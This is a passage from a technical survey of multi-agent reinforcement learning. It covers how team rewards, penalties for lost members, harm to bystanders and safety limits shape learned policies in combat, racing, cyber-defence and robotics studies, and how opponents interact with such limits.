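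When its possession rewards depended only on its own play, the learner became an attacker that chased the ball and shot. Also penalizing it when its teammate lost the ball turned it into a defender that passed to its teammate. The team then kept the ball longer, but its share of the goals fell from 74% to 66%. Zhao and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

The penalty for losing a teammate wasn't the only thing that determined an agent's role. When the researchers then trained a second player alongside the attacker with the same reward, the second player became a defender, apparently because its teammate was already attacking.

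Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, mixed personal and shared rewards in different proportions. Each agent's reward was

r = ψ × own reward + φ × team average + ω × average over all agents

with weights that add up to 1. In one of their games, six agents in three teams of two earned a point for each apple they picked. Apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river, which earned nothing.

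Fully selfish agents did worst. Agents that shared all rewards did better, but agents that received a mixture of 20% their own reward and 80% the overall average earned 33% more than those with full sharing. In a typical run, four agents cleaned and two picked apples under full sharing, while two cleaned and four picked under the mixture. Radke and colleagues suggest that under full sharing the cleaners received so much from other agents' apples that they never learned to pick their own. The teams in this game were not opponents and agents were not penalized for harm, so the study applies to losses in combat only by analogy.

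A similar mixture could divide the charge for deaths. Suppose that in the five-agent team, 20% of each agent's charge depends on its own death and 80% on the team average. Its own death then counts as 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, and each teammate's death counts as 0.16. With the independent risks assumed above, the agent would need about 1.8 times as many games to detect a change in its own risk as under a purely personal charge, compared with five times as many under the team average alone. The drawback is that each agent gives a teammate's death less than half the weight of its own.

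### Friendly fire in simulated air combat

*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varied which agents are penalized for friendly fire. Two aircraft with learned policies fought two scripted ones that carried more ammunition. Each side had an agile aircraft with rockets and a slower one with a longer-range cannon. A cannon shot can destroy any aircraft inside a cone in front of the shooter.

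In the basic reward, an aircraft earns between 1 and 2 points for destroying an enemy. It loses 2 if an enemy destroys it, 2 if it destroys its teammate, and 5 if it leaves the map. An aircraft loses nothing if its teammate shoots it down. One variant also deducts 2 points from the victim in that case. Another keeps the basic penalties but adds half of each teammate's reward to an aircraft's own.

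Over 1,000 test games per version, the basic reward gave the best combat results and reward sharing gave the worst. Penalizing the victim reduced friendly kills, but it also slightly reduced enemy kills and the team's other losses, and noticeably more games ended in a draw, with survivors on both sides. The paper concludes that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance.

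This experiment doesn't test that conclusion directly, because the shooter loses the same 2 points in both versions. Suppose a shot has a 60% chance of destroying an enemy, worth 1.5 points, and a 40% chance of destroying the teammate. Its expected value to the shooter is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.1 points, so the shooter should fire whether or not the victim is also penalized. In a two-aircraft team, the shooter and the victim also have separate policies, though these share one network layer. As printed, the formula gives more points for a kill when the aircraft has used more of its ammunition.

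The extra charge mainly gives an aircraft a reason to stay out of its teammate's line of fire. That could explain the draws, since two aircraft that keep well apart may find it harder to attack together. A more direct test would set the shooter's charge at, say, 0, 2 and 4 points, repeat the training several times at each level, and count wins and friendly kills. The paper describes many test games but no repeated training runs, so part of the result may be due to chance differences between runs.

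The conclusion also depends on measuring performance by wins. If the more cautious team lost fewer aircraft, neither policy is better at both winning and preserving aircraft. As a hypothetical example, if its win rate were 6 percentage points lower and it lost 0.2 fewer aircraft per game, a designer who weights each lost aircraft at more than 0.3 wins would prefer the cautious team.

The poor result for reward sharing is also hard to apply to sharing only the penalties for losses, because the tested version shared the rewards for kills too. Under sharing, the rocket aircraft's average reward rose and the cannon aircraft's fell, and the paper suggests that one agent may have become lazy and lived off the other's success. An agent that shared only the penalties couldn't benefit from its teammate's kills in this way.

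The full system also has a commander, a separate policy that orders each aircraft to attack or escape. The commander gains 1 point for each enemy destroyed and loses 1 for each aircraft lost, but its reward omits the penalty for friendly kills. This reward therefore does little to discourage orders that crowd its aircraft into each other's line of fire.

### When the agent dies before the reward arrives

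An agent's experience ends when it dies. Suppose a decoy dies at step 20, and its move lets its team win at step 100. If the learning algorithm counts only the rewards the decoy received while alive, it gives that move no credit for the win. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the posthumous credit assignment problem.

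The same problem distorts how blame is assigned. Suppose every living agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for each death on its team, including its own. An agent that expects three teammates to die can avoid 0.3 in penalties by dying first, which adds a penalty of only 0.1. An agent that abandons its post and dies at once is never penalized for the teammates who die later because it left.

The usual remedy is an absorbing state. After an agent dies, it receives a dummy observation, such as a row of zeros, until the game ends, and it keeps collecting the team's reward. This solves the credit problem in principle but makes learning harder, because the dummy has to differ from every real observation and the same dummy can precede either a victory or a defeat. Cohen and colleagues showed the difficulty by training small networks to average up to ten numbers, with dummy values replacing any that were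 missing. Training took longer when more of the numbers could be dummies. A network with attention, a layer that accepts any number of inputs and weighs them against one another, used only the numbers present and learned much faster.

Their algorithm, MA-POCA, applies this idea to teams. Its critic estimates the team's future return from the observations of living agents only. To train the critic at step t, the algorithm combines the rewards of the next n steps with the critic's own later estimate:

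G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(agents alive at step t + n)

Here r₁ is the first reward after step t. The algorithm averages over several values of n. Agents may die between steps t and t + n, but the team's reward does not depend on which agents survive. A win after an agent's death can therefore raise the estimated value of the moment before the death.

A second network estimates each agent's baseline from the agent's observation and the observations and actions of its living teammates, but not the agent's own action. The algorithm subtracts this baseline from the target, which gives the counterfactual comparison described earlier. Suppose an agent's baseline is 0.3 and its sacrifice leaves the team in a position worth 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the difference is +0.4, so training makes the sacrifice more likely even though the agent never receives the reward.

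Cohen and colleagues tested this in a game called Dungeon Escape. A team of five agents earns 1 point if at least one of them gets through a locked door. A green dragon holds the key, and an agent can kill it only by running into it, which also kills the agent. A teammate must then carry the key to the door while avoiding two other dragons.

With PPO, a standard algorithm that trained each agent separately, the teams solved the game only about half the time, when an agent ran into the green dragon by accident. Their reward fell during training as the agents learned to avoid the dragon. Someone who counted only deaths might have mistaken this for learned caution. MA-POCA reliably learned the sacrifice. COMA, an earlier method with the same kind of baseline but with absorbing states, also found the best policy eventually, but took much longer and varied more across the ten training runs. The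 dragons did not learn, and the reward included no penalty for deaths.

### When a sacrifice is a safety failure

Assigning credit more accurately to agents that have died makes a team better at sacrificing its members. Whether this is a failure depends on the designer's priorities. A team cannot win Dungeon Escape without a death. With a loss weight w, a win with one death scores 1 − w, and keeping everyone alive scores 0. The sacrifice is therefore the right choice unless w is above 1 or the designer forbids deaths altogether.

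A sacrifice can reduce total losses. In the earlier Lanchester example, sending a decoy to certain death lowered the team's losses from 5 to about 3.3, so even a designer who cared only about casualties would accept the sacrifice.

In less clear cases, the designer could block the sacrifice, retrain the team and compare the results. Suppose the win rate falls from 70% to 64% and the average number of teammates lost falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The original team was then giving up one teammate for every 12 points of win rate. That trade is acceptable at a loss weight of 0.1 but a failure at 0.2.

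Average losses also don't show whether the same agent dies every time. This matters a great deal if one aircraft has a pilot, though it may not if all five are identical drones. The piloted aircraft would need its own penalty or limit for losses.

### Dividing a team's limit

The simplest way to give each agent its own limit is to divide the team's limit equally. If a team of five may lose an average of 2.0 members per game, each agent may die in 40% of games. This can rule out useful specialisation. Suppose that under Screen the two agents that go ahead each die in 70% of games and the other three each die in 20%. The team loses 2.0 members per game on average and meets its limit, but the two agents in front exceed their individual limits. If all five took turns going ahead, each would die in 40% of games and meet its limit.

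*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) compares dividing a safety limit equally among agents with setting a single limit for the team. Its method, E2C, gives agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations, because agents under a safety limit may otherwise explore too little. In the main test, teams of six to ten simulated rovers had to gather at points of interest, often three or four at a time, without colliding. Both versions of E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO without limits and incurred about half the safety cost. The team limit worked better than individual limits in the most complex tasks.

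In three more games, three agents played against an adversary that also learned, and collisions again counted as the safety cost. The study is one of the few to combine a team, a learning opponent and a separate safety cost, although the opponent was a single agent. In one game, the team-limit version reached its best result in about half the steps that earlier constrained methods needed. In the other two, team and individual limits worked about equally well. Without the exploration bonus, constrained agents sometimes stood still early in training to avoid collisions and then failed the task.

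Aydeniz and colleagues also extend the theoretical bound of Gu and colleagues to costs that depend on every agent's actions. As printed, the new bound can still miss harm that a teammate causes, because it includes the direct effect of only one agent's policy change. Suppose the team incurs a cost of 1 at every step when agent 1 is away from its post, and agent 1 raises its chance of being away from 50% to 60%. When the bound is applied to agent 2, the direct effect is zero because agent 2's policy hasn't changed. With a discount factor of 0.1, the expected cost rises by 0.11, but the bound's allowance for changes in all the policies is only 0.005. The experiments don't rely on this bound, because E2C enforces its limits with Lagrange multipliers.

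Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include a direct term for each agent and let the shares differ. Two four-legged robots carry a load through narrow spaces. They share a cost for hitting obstacles and for moving against each other along the link between them. At each update, the algorithm divides the remaining room under the team's limit, d, between robots a and b:

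c_a + c_b = d

A larger share lets a robot make bigger changes to its policy, which may lead it to take charge of navigation, while a smaller share keeps the changes small. The algorithm uses Bayesian optimisation to find the split. It scores the policies that result from each split by their reward minus their cost, and uses the scores so far to predict which split to try next. It keeps only recent trials, because the robots continue to learn. Lei and colleagues report a higher success rate than existing methods in tests without an opponent, both in simulation and on real robots. The search has to find only one number for two robots, but it would have to find four for a team of five, and the best split might change whenever the agents swapped roles.

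*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the cost among teammates again at every step. In its example, three robots are pushing a load that is about to hit an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but dividing the cost equally discourages all three and can leave them stuck.

SafeDiSTL charges the team only when its worst violation so far gets worse. If the load overlaps an obstacle by 0, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.5 units, the charges are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the worst overlap of 0.5. (If the cost were the number of dead teammates, each new death would add exactly 1.) The algorithm then works out how strongly each robot's action at that step affects the safety margin over the whole run. It does this by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion, which captures delayed effects as well as immediate ones. With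 N robots, robot i's charge is

N × (increase in the worst violation) × (robot i's influence / total influence)

If three robots have influences of 6, 3 and 1, an increase of 0.3 gives them charges of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, which still average 0.3. The Lagrange multiplier depends on the team's total cost, so charging them unequally doesn't loosen the limit.

In the transport test, a run counted as a safe success if the load reached the goal without touching an obstacle:

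| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MAPPO without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

SafeDiSTL had the most safe successes at every level, although almost every run still failed with three obstacles. It reached the goal less often than unrestricted MAPPO, in 42% of runs against 76% with one obstacle. In a traffic-control test, it kept about 71% of unrestricted MAPPO's completed trips while nearly eliminating overloads. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO reduced overloads to a similar level but kept only 43% and 48% of the trips. The main comparison doesn't show how much of SafeDiSTL's advantage came from dividing the charge, because the other methods also used a different cost, which charged for violations at every step.

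The division also ignores the direction of an agent's influence, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that is pushing the load away from the obstacle could receive the largest charge because its push has the most effect. None of their tests had an opponent, and the method would be harder to apply to combat. Covering a teammate or abandoning it is a discrete choice, so it has no derivative, and a small change in aim may have no effect until it turns a miss into a hit. The designer could instead rerun the simulation with one agent's action changed and count the deaths again, but a single rerun may differ by luck alone, so each comparison would take many reruns.

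## Collateral damage and harm the score does not count

A reward for winning gives agents some reason to protect their own team, because survivors help it win. Collateral damage is harm that the game's score doesn't count, and the reward gives agents no reason to avoid it, because harming a bystander who takes no part in the fight doesn't affect who wins. Sparing bystanders can even make a team lose, for example if it holds its fire while someone crosses the street and the enemy keeps shooting.

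### Adding bystanders to the four policies

Suppose the five-agent team now fights in a town where people live. Measured attacks only from good positions. We can assume many of these are inside occupied buildings, which then draw enemy fire. The last column is invented, like the rest of the example.

| Policy | Games won | Teammates lost per game | Bystanders harmed per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 80% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
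| Screen | 72% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Measured | 70% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Hold back | 5% | 0.2 | 0.0 |

If the score ignores harm to bystanders, raising the loss weight w from 0.05 to 0.2 changes the best policy from Rush to Measured. The switch saves 1.5 teammates per game but harms 0.7 more bystanders.

The designer can add a second price, v, for each bystander harmed:

J = P(win) − w × E[teammates lost] − v × E[bystanders harmed]

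With w at 0.2, Measured is best when v is below 0.08, Screen is best when v is between 0.08 and 1.55, and Hold back is best when v is above 1.55. When only wins and teammates counted, no penalty could make Screen the best policy. Leaving a harm out of the reward can therefore rule out the policy the designer would prefer.

A limit on lost teammates also ignores harm to bystanders. The mixture of Rush and Measured that met the limit of 2.0 has a win rate 1.3 percentage points higher than Screen's, but it harms 0.97 bystanders per game, nearly five times as many as Screen. A second limit of, say, 0.5 harmed bystanders per game would rule out this mixture.

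### Racing against people

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent that learned to race in a realistic PlayStation driving game. In 2021, a team of four cars driven by GT Sophy raced four of the world's best human players in two matches. Each team's score was the sum of its cars' points, from 10 for first place to 1 for last, with double points in the third and final race.

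The four cars were scored as a team, but in training each car's reward depended only on its own driving. The reward increased for progress along the track and for overtaking, and decreased for leaving the course, hitting a wall or touching another car.

In racing, the people at risk are opponents rather than bystanders, so harming them may directly help a driver win. A small bump at the wrong moment can make a rival lose control. Human stewards review collisions and can penalize a driver by requiring the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. Their rules are ambiguous and depend on context, and GT Sophy received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched, not a ruling on who deserved a penalty.

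Wurman and colleagues tried to assign blame for each collision and penalize the agent accordingly, but stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers penalized any contact, regardless of fault. They also added a penalty for hitting a car from behind, which grew with the square of the difference in speed between the two cars.

On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the penalty for any contact made the agents very timid. The researchers instead added another fixed penalty there for contact that was probably unsporting, such as sideswiping a rival on a straight.

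Some invented numbers show why this can work. Suppose overtaking is worth 1 point. A reckless pass leads to contact 30% of the time, including unsporting contact 20% of the time. A careful pass leads to contact 20% of the time, including unsporting contact 2% of the time. If the designer penalizes only contact in general, the penalty has to be between 3.3 and 5 points. With a lower penalty the agent still makes reckless passes, and with a higher one it stops overtaking altogether. If the designer instead sets a penalty of 2 for any contact plus 4 for unsporting contact, the average penalty is 1.4 points for a reckless pass and 0.48 for a careful one, which leaves much more room for error in setting the penalties.

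GT Sophy's behavior also depended on its training opponents. When it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, it became too aggressive, and when it trained against aggressive opponents, it became less competitive. Racing only copies of itself didn't prepare it for people. A human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and if GT Sophy is following and hasn't learned to allow for this, it will hit the human's car and receive a penalty. The researchers therefore trained it against a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

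The human team won the first event, on 2 July 2021, by 86 points to 70. The researchers then improved the training, enlarged the network, made small changes to the rewards and inputs, and chose better training opponents. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. Because the researchers made all these changes between the two events, the scores don't show what the reward changes contributed.

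In a separate test of the collision penalties, the researchers removed parts of them, retrained the agent and ran four-against-four races against the October version. The retrained agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

The penalties didn't eliminate misconduct. In the October race at Sarthe, GT Sophy's cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. Because the researchers expected trouble at the crowded start, GT Sophy's cars used a more careful policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. But its car in first position still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, though it recovered to win. In a friendly rematch right after, GT Sophy used the careful policy for the whole race, with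 similar results. This suggests that the extra caution did little to hurt its results, but it was only one race.

People made the final choice between speed and good behaviour. The researchers saved thousands of policies and kept those on the Pareto front for lap time, collisions and leaving the course. A committee reviewed the best candidates, which then raced against each other and against test drivers, whose opinions also informed the choice.

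### Defending a network that people are using

*CAGE Challenge 4* includes third parties in the score from the start. The challenge comes from TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers designed it specifically to test multi-agent reinforcement learning. Five agents defend a military base's computer network against a scripted attacker while simulated users try to work on every machine.

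The users need protection, but they can also let the attacker in. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that a user may fall for a phishing email and give the attacker access to a computer. A team rewarded only for keeping the attacker out would therefore have a reason to cut the users off.

The defenders start each game at zero and can only lose points. The penalties depend on the part of the network and the phase of the game, as these examples show:

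| Part of the network | User can't work locally | User can't reach a service | Attacker disrupts a machine, or user reaches a compromised service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, all phases | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Operational zone A, before the missions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operational zone A, during mission A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Contractor network, before the missions | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Contractor network, during either mission | 0 | 0 | 0 |

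A defender can restore a computer to a known good state, but this takes five steps, during which its user can't work on it. The simulator also deducts one point for each restore, a deduction that *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found missing from TTCP's reward tables. If the user tries to work on two of the five steps, a restore in operational zone A during mission A loses 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 points, so it improves the score only if it prevents at least three disruptions by the attacker. The same restore at headquarters loses 3 points, which a single prevented disruption makes up for.

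TTCP ranks defenders by their average score over 100 games of 500 steps. On the final leaderboard, the defender KEEP has −193.68, and only 4.65 points separate the first and second entries. A later defender, H-MARL Expert, scored −129.53 in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024). Rice and colleagues closely reproduced both scores. They also found that KEEP's 100-game average has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so chance alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the top two entries.

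H-MARL's much larger lead over KEEP doesn't mean that its users were much better off. In the audit's own runs, H-MARL led by 50.9 points, but 40.3 of those came from the penalty for restores. The rest of the score, which combines lost service with the attacker's disruption, differed by only about 11 points.

The restore charge is also a poor measure of harm because it applies even to restores that are never carried out. If a defender orders a restore while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the order but still charges the point. H-MARL and KEEP both normally check for this. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, its score fell by 146 points per game, even though every action carried out on the network was the same as before and the simulated users were no worse off.

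A total score also doesn't show how much service the users lost, or whether the attacker or the defenders caused the loss. CAGE Challenge 4's evaluation script doesn't record rewards step by step, and the simulator's function for dividing the reward among computers fails with an error. A designer who wanted to limit the harm that defenders do to users would first have to build a way to measure it. The challenge has a team, an opponent and harm to third parties, but the standard opponent is scripted and the harm is part of the score. Rice and colleagues know of no network defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

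### Harms that training leaves out or rarely meets

Even a score designed around users can ignore harm to some of them. The defenders lose 5 points when a contractor can't reach a service before the missions begin, but they lose nothing when this happens during either mission. This may reflect the commander's priorities, but it also means defenders have no direct reason to keep that service running during a mission.

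A harm that the cost function counts can also be too rare for the agents to learn from. Suppose a policy injures a bystander in one game out of 10,000. The chance of seeing no injuries in 1,000 training games is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Rare harms are also hard to rule out by testing, since 1,000 test games without an injury are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000.

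Wurman and colleagues faced a version of this that they call the exposure problem, in which some situations arise only if opponents behave in a particular way. They asked a retired competitive driver to identify the critical situations on each track, then started many training runs from those situations. At Sarthe, they also saved the moments just before GT Sophy lost control of its car and started further practice from them.

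Starting more training games in dangerous situations gives agents more experience of danger, but it distorts the average harm measured in training. If a situation arises in 0.1% of real games but 10% of training games start in it, any harm in it counts about 100 times as much as it would in normal play. If the designer has set a limit on average harm, the team could become far more cautious than intended. The designer can correct for this by giving those games less weight in the average. It is harder to practise for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of and that haven't come up in training.

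### Turning a legal judgement into a reward

Some harms are easy to observe but hard to judge. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, so a limit on average harm doesn't enforce it, because such a limit still allows an occasional very harmful attack.

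In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis (2026) trained agents to classify attacks as proportional or disproportional. Each of the 54 possible scenarios combines four features: the severity of civilian injuries, the severity of civilian deaths, whether objects are damaged, and the size of the military advantage. An agent receives +10 if its answer matches the label and −10 if it doesn't. The labels come from rules that encode expert judgement, not from court decisions or observed attacks.

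Maathuis compared two learning algorithms, PPO and SARSA, on two versions of the task. Injuries included only physical harm in the first version, and psychological harm as well in the second. PPO classified every scenario correctly in both versions. SARSA, an older method that learns a value for each answer in each scenario, got about 44% right in the first version and 41% in the second. Both scores are worse than always giving the more common of the two possible answers, which would be right at least 50% of the time.

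PPO's perfect score means only that it reproduced the rules, which a 54-entry table could also do. The task has no teams, opponents or battlefield actions. Before it starts, someone has already done the hardest work, which is estimating the harm and the advantage and deciding which combinations are excessive. Maathuis acknowledges that the model may be overfitted and suggests adding more variables and data.

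An attack that physically injures few people but terrorises a neighbourhood could have a low injury rating in the first version and a high one in the second. PPO scored 100% under both definitions, so accuracy can't settle what should count as harm.

### Safety rules written in words

Designers can often describe a harm in a sentence more easily than they can write a formula for it. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, present SMALL, a method that turns written rules into safety costs. A language model first shortens the rule, and a hand-written program describes what each agent observes in words. A second language model then decides whether the agent is breaking the rule. A separate text encoder measures how closely the description matches the rule. The predicted cost is

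cost = violation (0 or 1) × closeness of match

If the language model finds a violation and the match is 0.6, the cost is 0.6. If it finds none, the cost is zero, however close the match. Training subtracts these costs, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward. The size of the cost reflects how relevant the rule is to the situation, not how serious the harm is. A robot that brushes against a vase could match "avoid the vases" just as closely as one that smashes it.

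The researchers tested SMALL on LaMaSafe, a set of tasks they built for this purpose. In one, agents cross a grid while avoiding hazards such as lava. In another, simulated robots move to goals without touching vases or entering marked areas. In the third, five learning cars share a road with five that don't learn, under rules from the UK Highway Code. All the learning agents cooperate, and there is no opposing team.

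The most detailed results come from an easy task with two four-legged robots. The researchers compared SMALL with HAPPO, the same learning algorithm without the predicted costs, and with versions of SMALL that lacked one part. The cost here counts actual violations, which the agents never saw during training.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
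| SMALL, random numbers in place of the encoded rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL, without the violation decision | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three-quarters and reward by 7%. When random numbers replaced the encoded rule, violations rose above HAPPO's level, so the content of the rule mattered. Without the step that decides whether a violation occurred, agents were penalized whenever a situation resembled the rule, even if they hadn't broken it. They became overcautious and lost more than half of their reward, while violations dropped only slightly. These averages come from only three training runs per method.

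HAPPO received the rule as an input but had no incentive to follow it, so this comparison doesn't show how well SMALL would do against a method with a hand-written penalty. A test with the same learning algorithm and a numerical penalty for each violation would show how much accuracy the language models lose. Such a penalty might work better for the easy-to-count harms in LaMaSafe. The case for written rules is stronger for harms that designers can't easily express as a formula, but LaMaSafe doesn't test those.

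Wang and colleagues say that SMALL provides no formal safety guarantees, and violations remained in their tests. They suggest combining it with a safety filter that checks actions before agents carry them out. SMALL also depends on the program that describes each agent's surroundings to the language model. If the descriptions leave out bystanders, the model can't detect that an agent is breaking a rule against harming them, however clearly the rule is written.

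## What an opponent does to a safety requirement

In most of the safety tests described so far, nobody was trying to make the team lose more members or break a limit. An opponent that learns may do this, either to hurt the team or because it wins more games that way. A penalty or limit on lost members can therefore change how both the opponent and the team play.

### A price on losses ends the zero-sum game

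Suppose the payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, minus 0.1 for each member a team loses. If the winning team loses two members and the losing team loses five, their payoffs are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. These add up to −0.7, or −0.1 for each of the seven deaths. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both teams would gain if the same team won with fewer deaths on each side.

Subtracting the other side's payoff makes the game zero-sum again. The winner then receives 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 and the loser −2.3. But this also turns the enemy's penalty for each death into a bonus, so each team now gains 0.1 for every enemy it kills. If the designer added the penalty to reduce harm, the subtracted payoff would instead train both teams to cause more.

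Leaving the game as it is means giving up some useful guarantees. A two-player zero-sum game normally has a value, an average payoff that one player can guarantee itself and that the other can stop it from exceeding. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, point out that a Nash equilibrium in these games is the same as this worst-case solution. All equilibria therefore give each player the same average payoff, and a player that has learned its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least the value on average against any opponent.

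A small invented game shows what can happen without these guarantees. Two equal teams each decide whether to attack or withdraw:

| | Enemy attacks | Enemy withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Team attacks | Each side wins half the time and loses four members | Team wins without a fight |
| Team withdraws | Enemy wins without a fight | Draw |

If there is no penalty for deaths, attacking is better whatever the enemy does, and it guarantees an average payoff of at least 0. With a penalty of 0.1 per death, each side gets −0.4 from a fight, which is still better than the −1 for conceding. Both teams therefore attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

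With a charge of 0.3, a fight gives each team −1.2, so withdrawing is better than fighting. (This charge corresponds to a loss weight w of 0.15, because a win is worth 2 points more than a defeat.) The game now has three equilibria. In two of them, one team attacks and receives 1 while the other withdraws and receives −1. In the third, both teams choose at random. If each team has learned the equilibrium that favours itself, both attack and receive −1.2. A team can guarantee itself at most −1, by always withdrawing.

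### A limit that holds only against some opponents

Whether a team meets a limit on losses depends on its opponent, even though the limit doesn't change the payoffs. Measured loses 1.5 teammates per game against the opponent it trained with, which is within a cap of 2.0. Suppose it then meets an opponent that hunts weakened units. Pulling damaged agents out of a fight protects them only if the enemy doesn't chase them, so Measured now loses 2.6 per game and breaks the cap with the same policy.

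The formula for the limit should therefore include the opponent's policy σ:

J_C(π, σ) ≤ d

The designer also has to specify which opponents the cap covers. If it applies to the average over all training games, adding the hunter to the training mix may make little difference. With the hunter in 30% of games, Measured would lose 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2.6 = 1.83 teammates on average. That meets the cap, even though the team's average loss against the hunter, 2.6, exceeds it. Lagrangian training has the same problem if its multiplier responds only to the overall average.

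A stricter designer could require the team to meet the cap against each opponent separately. Suppose the hunter raises average losses to 3.5 for Rush, 2.2 for Screen and 0.4 for Hold back. Hold back is now the only one of the four policies that meets the cap, and it wins 5% of games. The team can do better by playing Screen in eight games out of nine and Hold back in the other. It then loses 2.0 teammates per game against the hunter and wins 64.6% of games against the training opponent. The best mixture under the original cap won 73.3%, so extending the cap to one more opponent lowers the win rate by about 9 points. A third opponent could still push losses above the cap.

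An opponent can make limits on some harms impossible to meet just by being unpredictable. *Mixed Strategy Constraints in Continuous Games* (2024) studies limits that depend on the opponent, such as avoiding collisions, in games where both sides may choose at random between plans. It caps the probability of a violation, because a player often can't rule one out when the opponent chooses at random.

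Suppose a team's robot and an opponent's robot approach each other on a road with two lanes and collide if they choose the same lane. If the opponent takes the left lane 90% of the time, the team can keep the risk of a collision at or below 20% by taking the right lane at least 87.5% of the time. If the opponent chooses each lane half the time, the risk is 50% whatever the team does.

### Limits as threats

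An opponent that knows about a limit can also use it to win. In the earlier game of attacking and withdrawing, suppose there is no penalty for deaths, but the team may lose at most 2.0 members per game on average. If the enemy always attacks, the team loses four members in every fight, so it can fight in only half of its games. It wins half of those fights and concedes the other games, so it wins 25% overall. Without the limit, it would fight every time and win 50%.

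A learning opponent can learn to exploit this without reading the team's specification. Attacking would work unusually well, so the opponent would learn to do it more often. Keeping the cap secret is therefore unlikely to help for long.

If both sides have the same cap, a threat benefits whichever side commits to it first. Suppose the team attacks with probability p and the enemy with probability q. A fight happens with probability pq, so both sides meet the cap when 4pq ≤ 2. The team's average payoff is p − q, so each side wants to attack as often as its cap allows. If the enemy always attacks, the team can attack only half the time and receives −0.5. If the team is the first to commit to always attacking, it receives +0.5.

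*Constrained Games* (Altman and Solan, 2009) shows that a model of a game like this must include, besides payoffs and limits, how much each player cares whether the others meet their limits. The three attitudes it studies, one of which is indifference, lead to completely different equilibria. An indifferent enemy attacks because attacking wins games. An enemy that wanted the team to break its cap might also attack when it expects to lose. In a training exercise that stops as soon as either side breaks a limit, the enemy might have to hold back to keep the exercise going.

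There is little direct evidence on whether learned opponents make such threats. GT Sophy, which lost reward for any contact between cars, became less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. This fits the pattern, but Wurman and colleagues didn't set out to test it, and other explanations are possible.

### What a team can guarantee

A designer can still look for a worst-case guarantee when the game isn't zero-sum. They choose a score, such as the win rate minus a penalty for lost agents, and assume that the opponent will do whatever lowers it most. This is pessimistic if the real opponent mainly wants to win, because it allows for one that would give up a win to kill one more agent. But the team's average score can't fall below the guarantee, whatever the opponent wants.

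*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, the policy with the best worst-case outcome for a team whose members choose their actions independently. A more recent paper, *Team-Maxmin Equilibrium*, notes that this equilibrium always exists and is unique except in degenerate cases. These properties make it attractive for security problems in which a defender controls several resources that can't communicate.

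The guarantee may be much weaker for a team than for a single player, though. In the lecture notes *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, Farina (2021) works through a game in which two teammates and an opponent each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. The team wins 1 from the opponent if all three pennies match, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

If each teammate chooses heads half the time, both choose heads in a quarter of games and both choose tails in another quarter. The team therefore wins 1/4 on average, whatever the opponent does. No other pair of independent choices guarantees more. If both teammates chose heads 60% of the time, for example, an opponent that always chose tails would hold them to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

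The opponent, however, can't guarantee holding the team to 1/4. Its best policy is to choose heads half the time, and the team can then win half of all games by always choosing heads. So the team gets 1/4 if it commits to its policy first, and 1/2 if the opponent does. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, these numbers would be equal. Here they differ even though the payoffs are exactly opposite, so a team game can lack a single value even without a penalty on losses.

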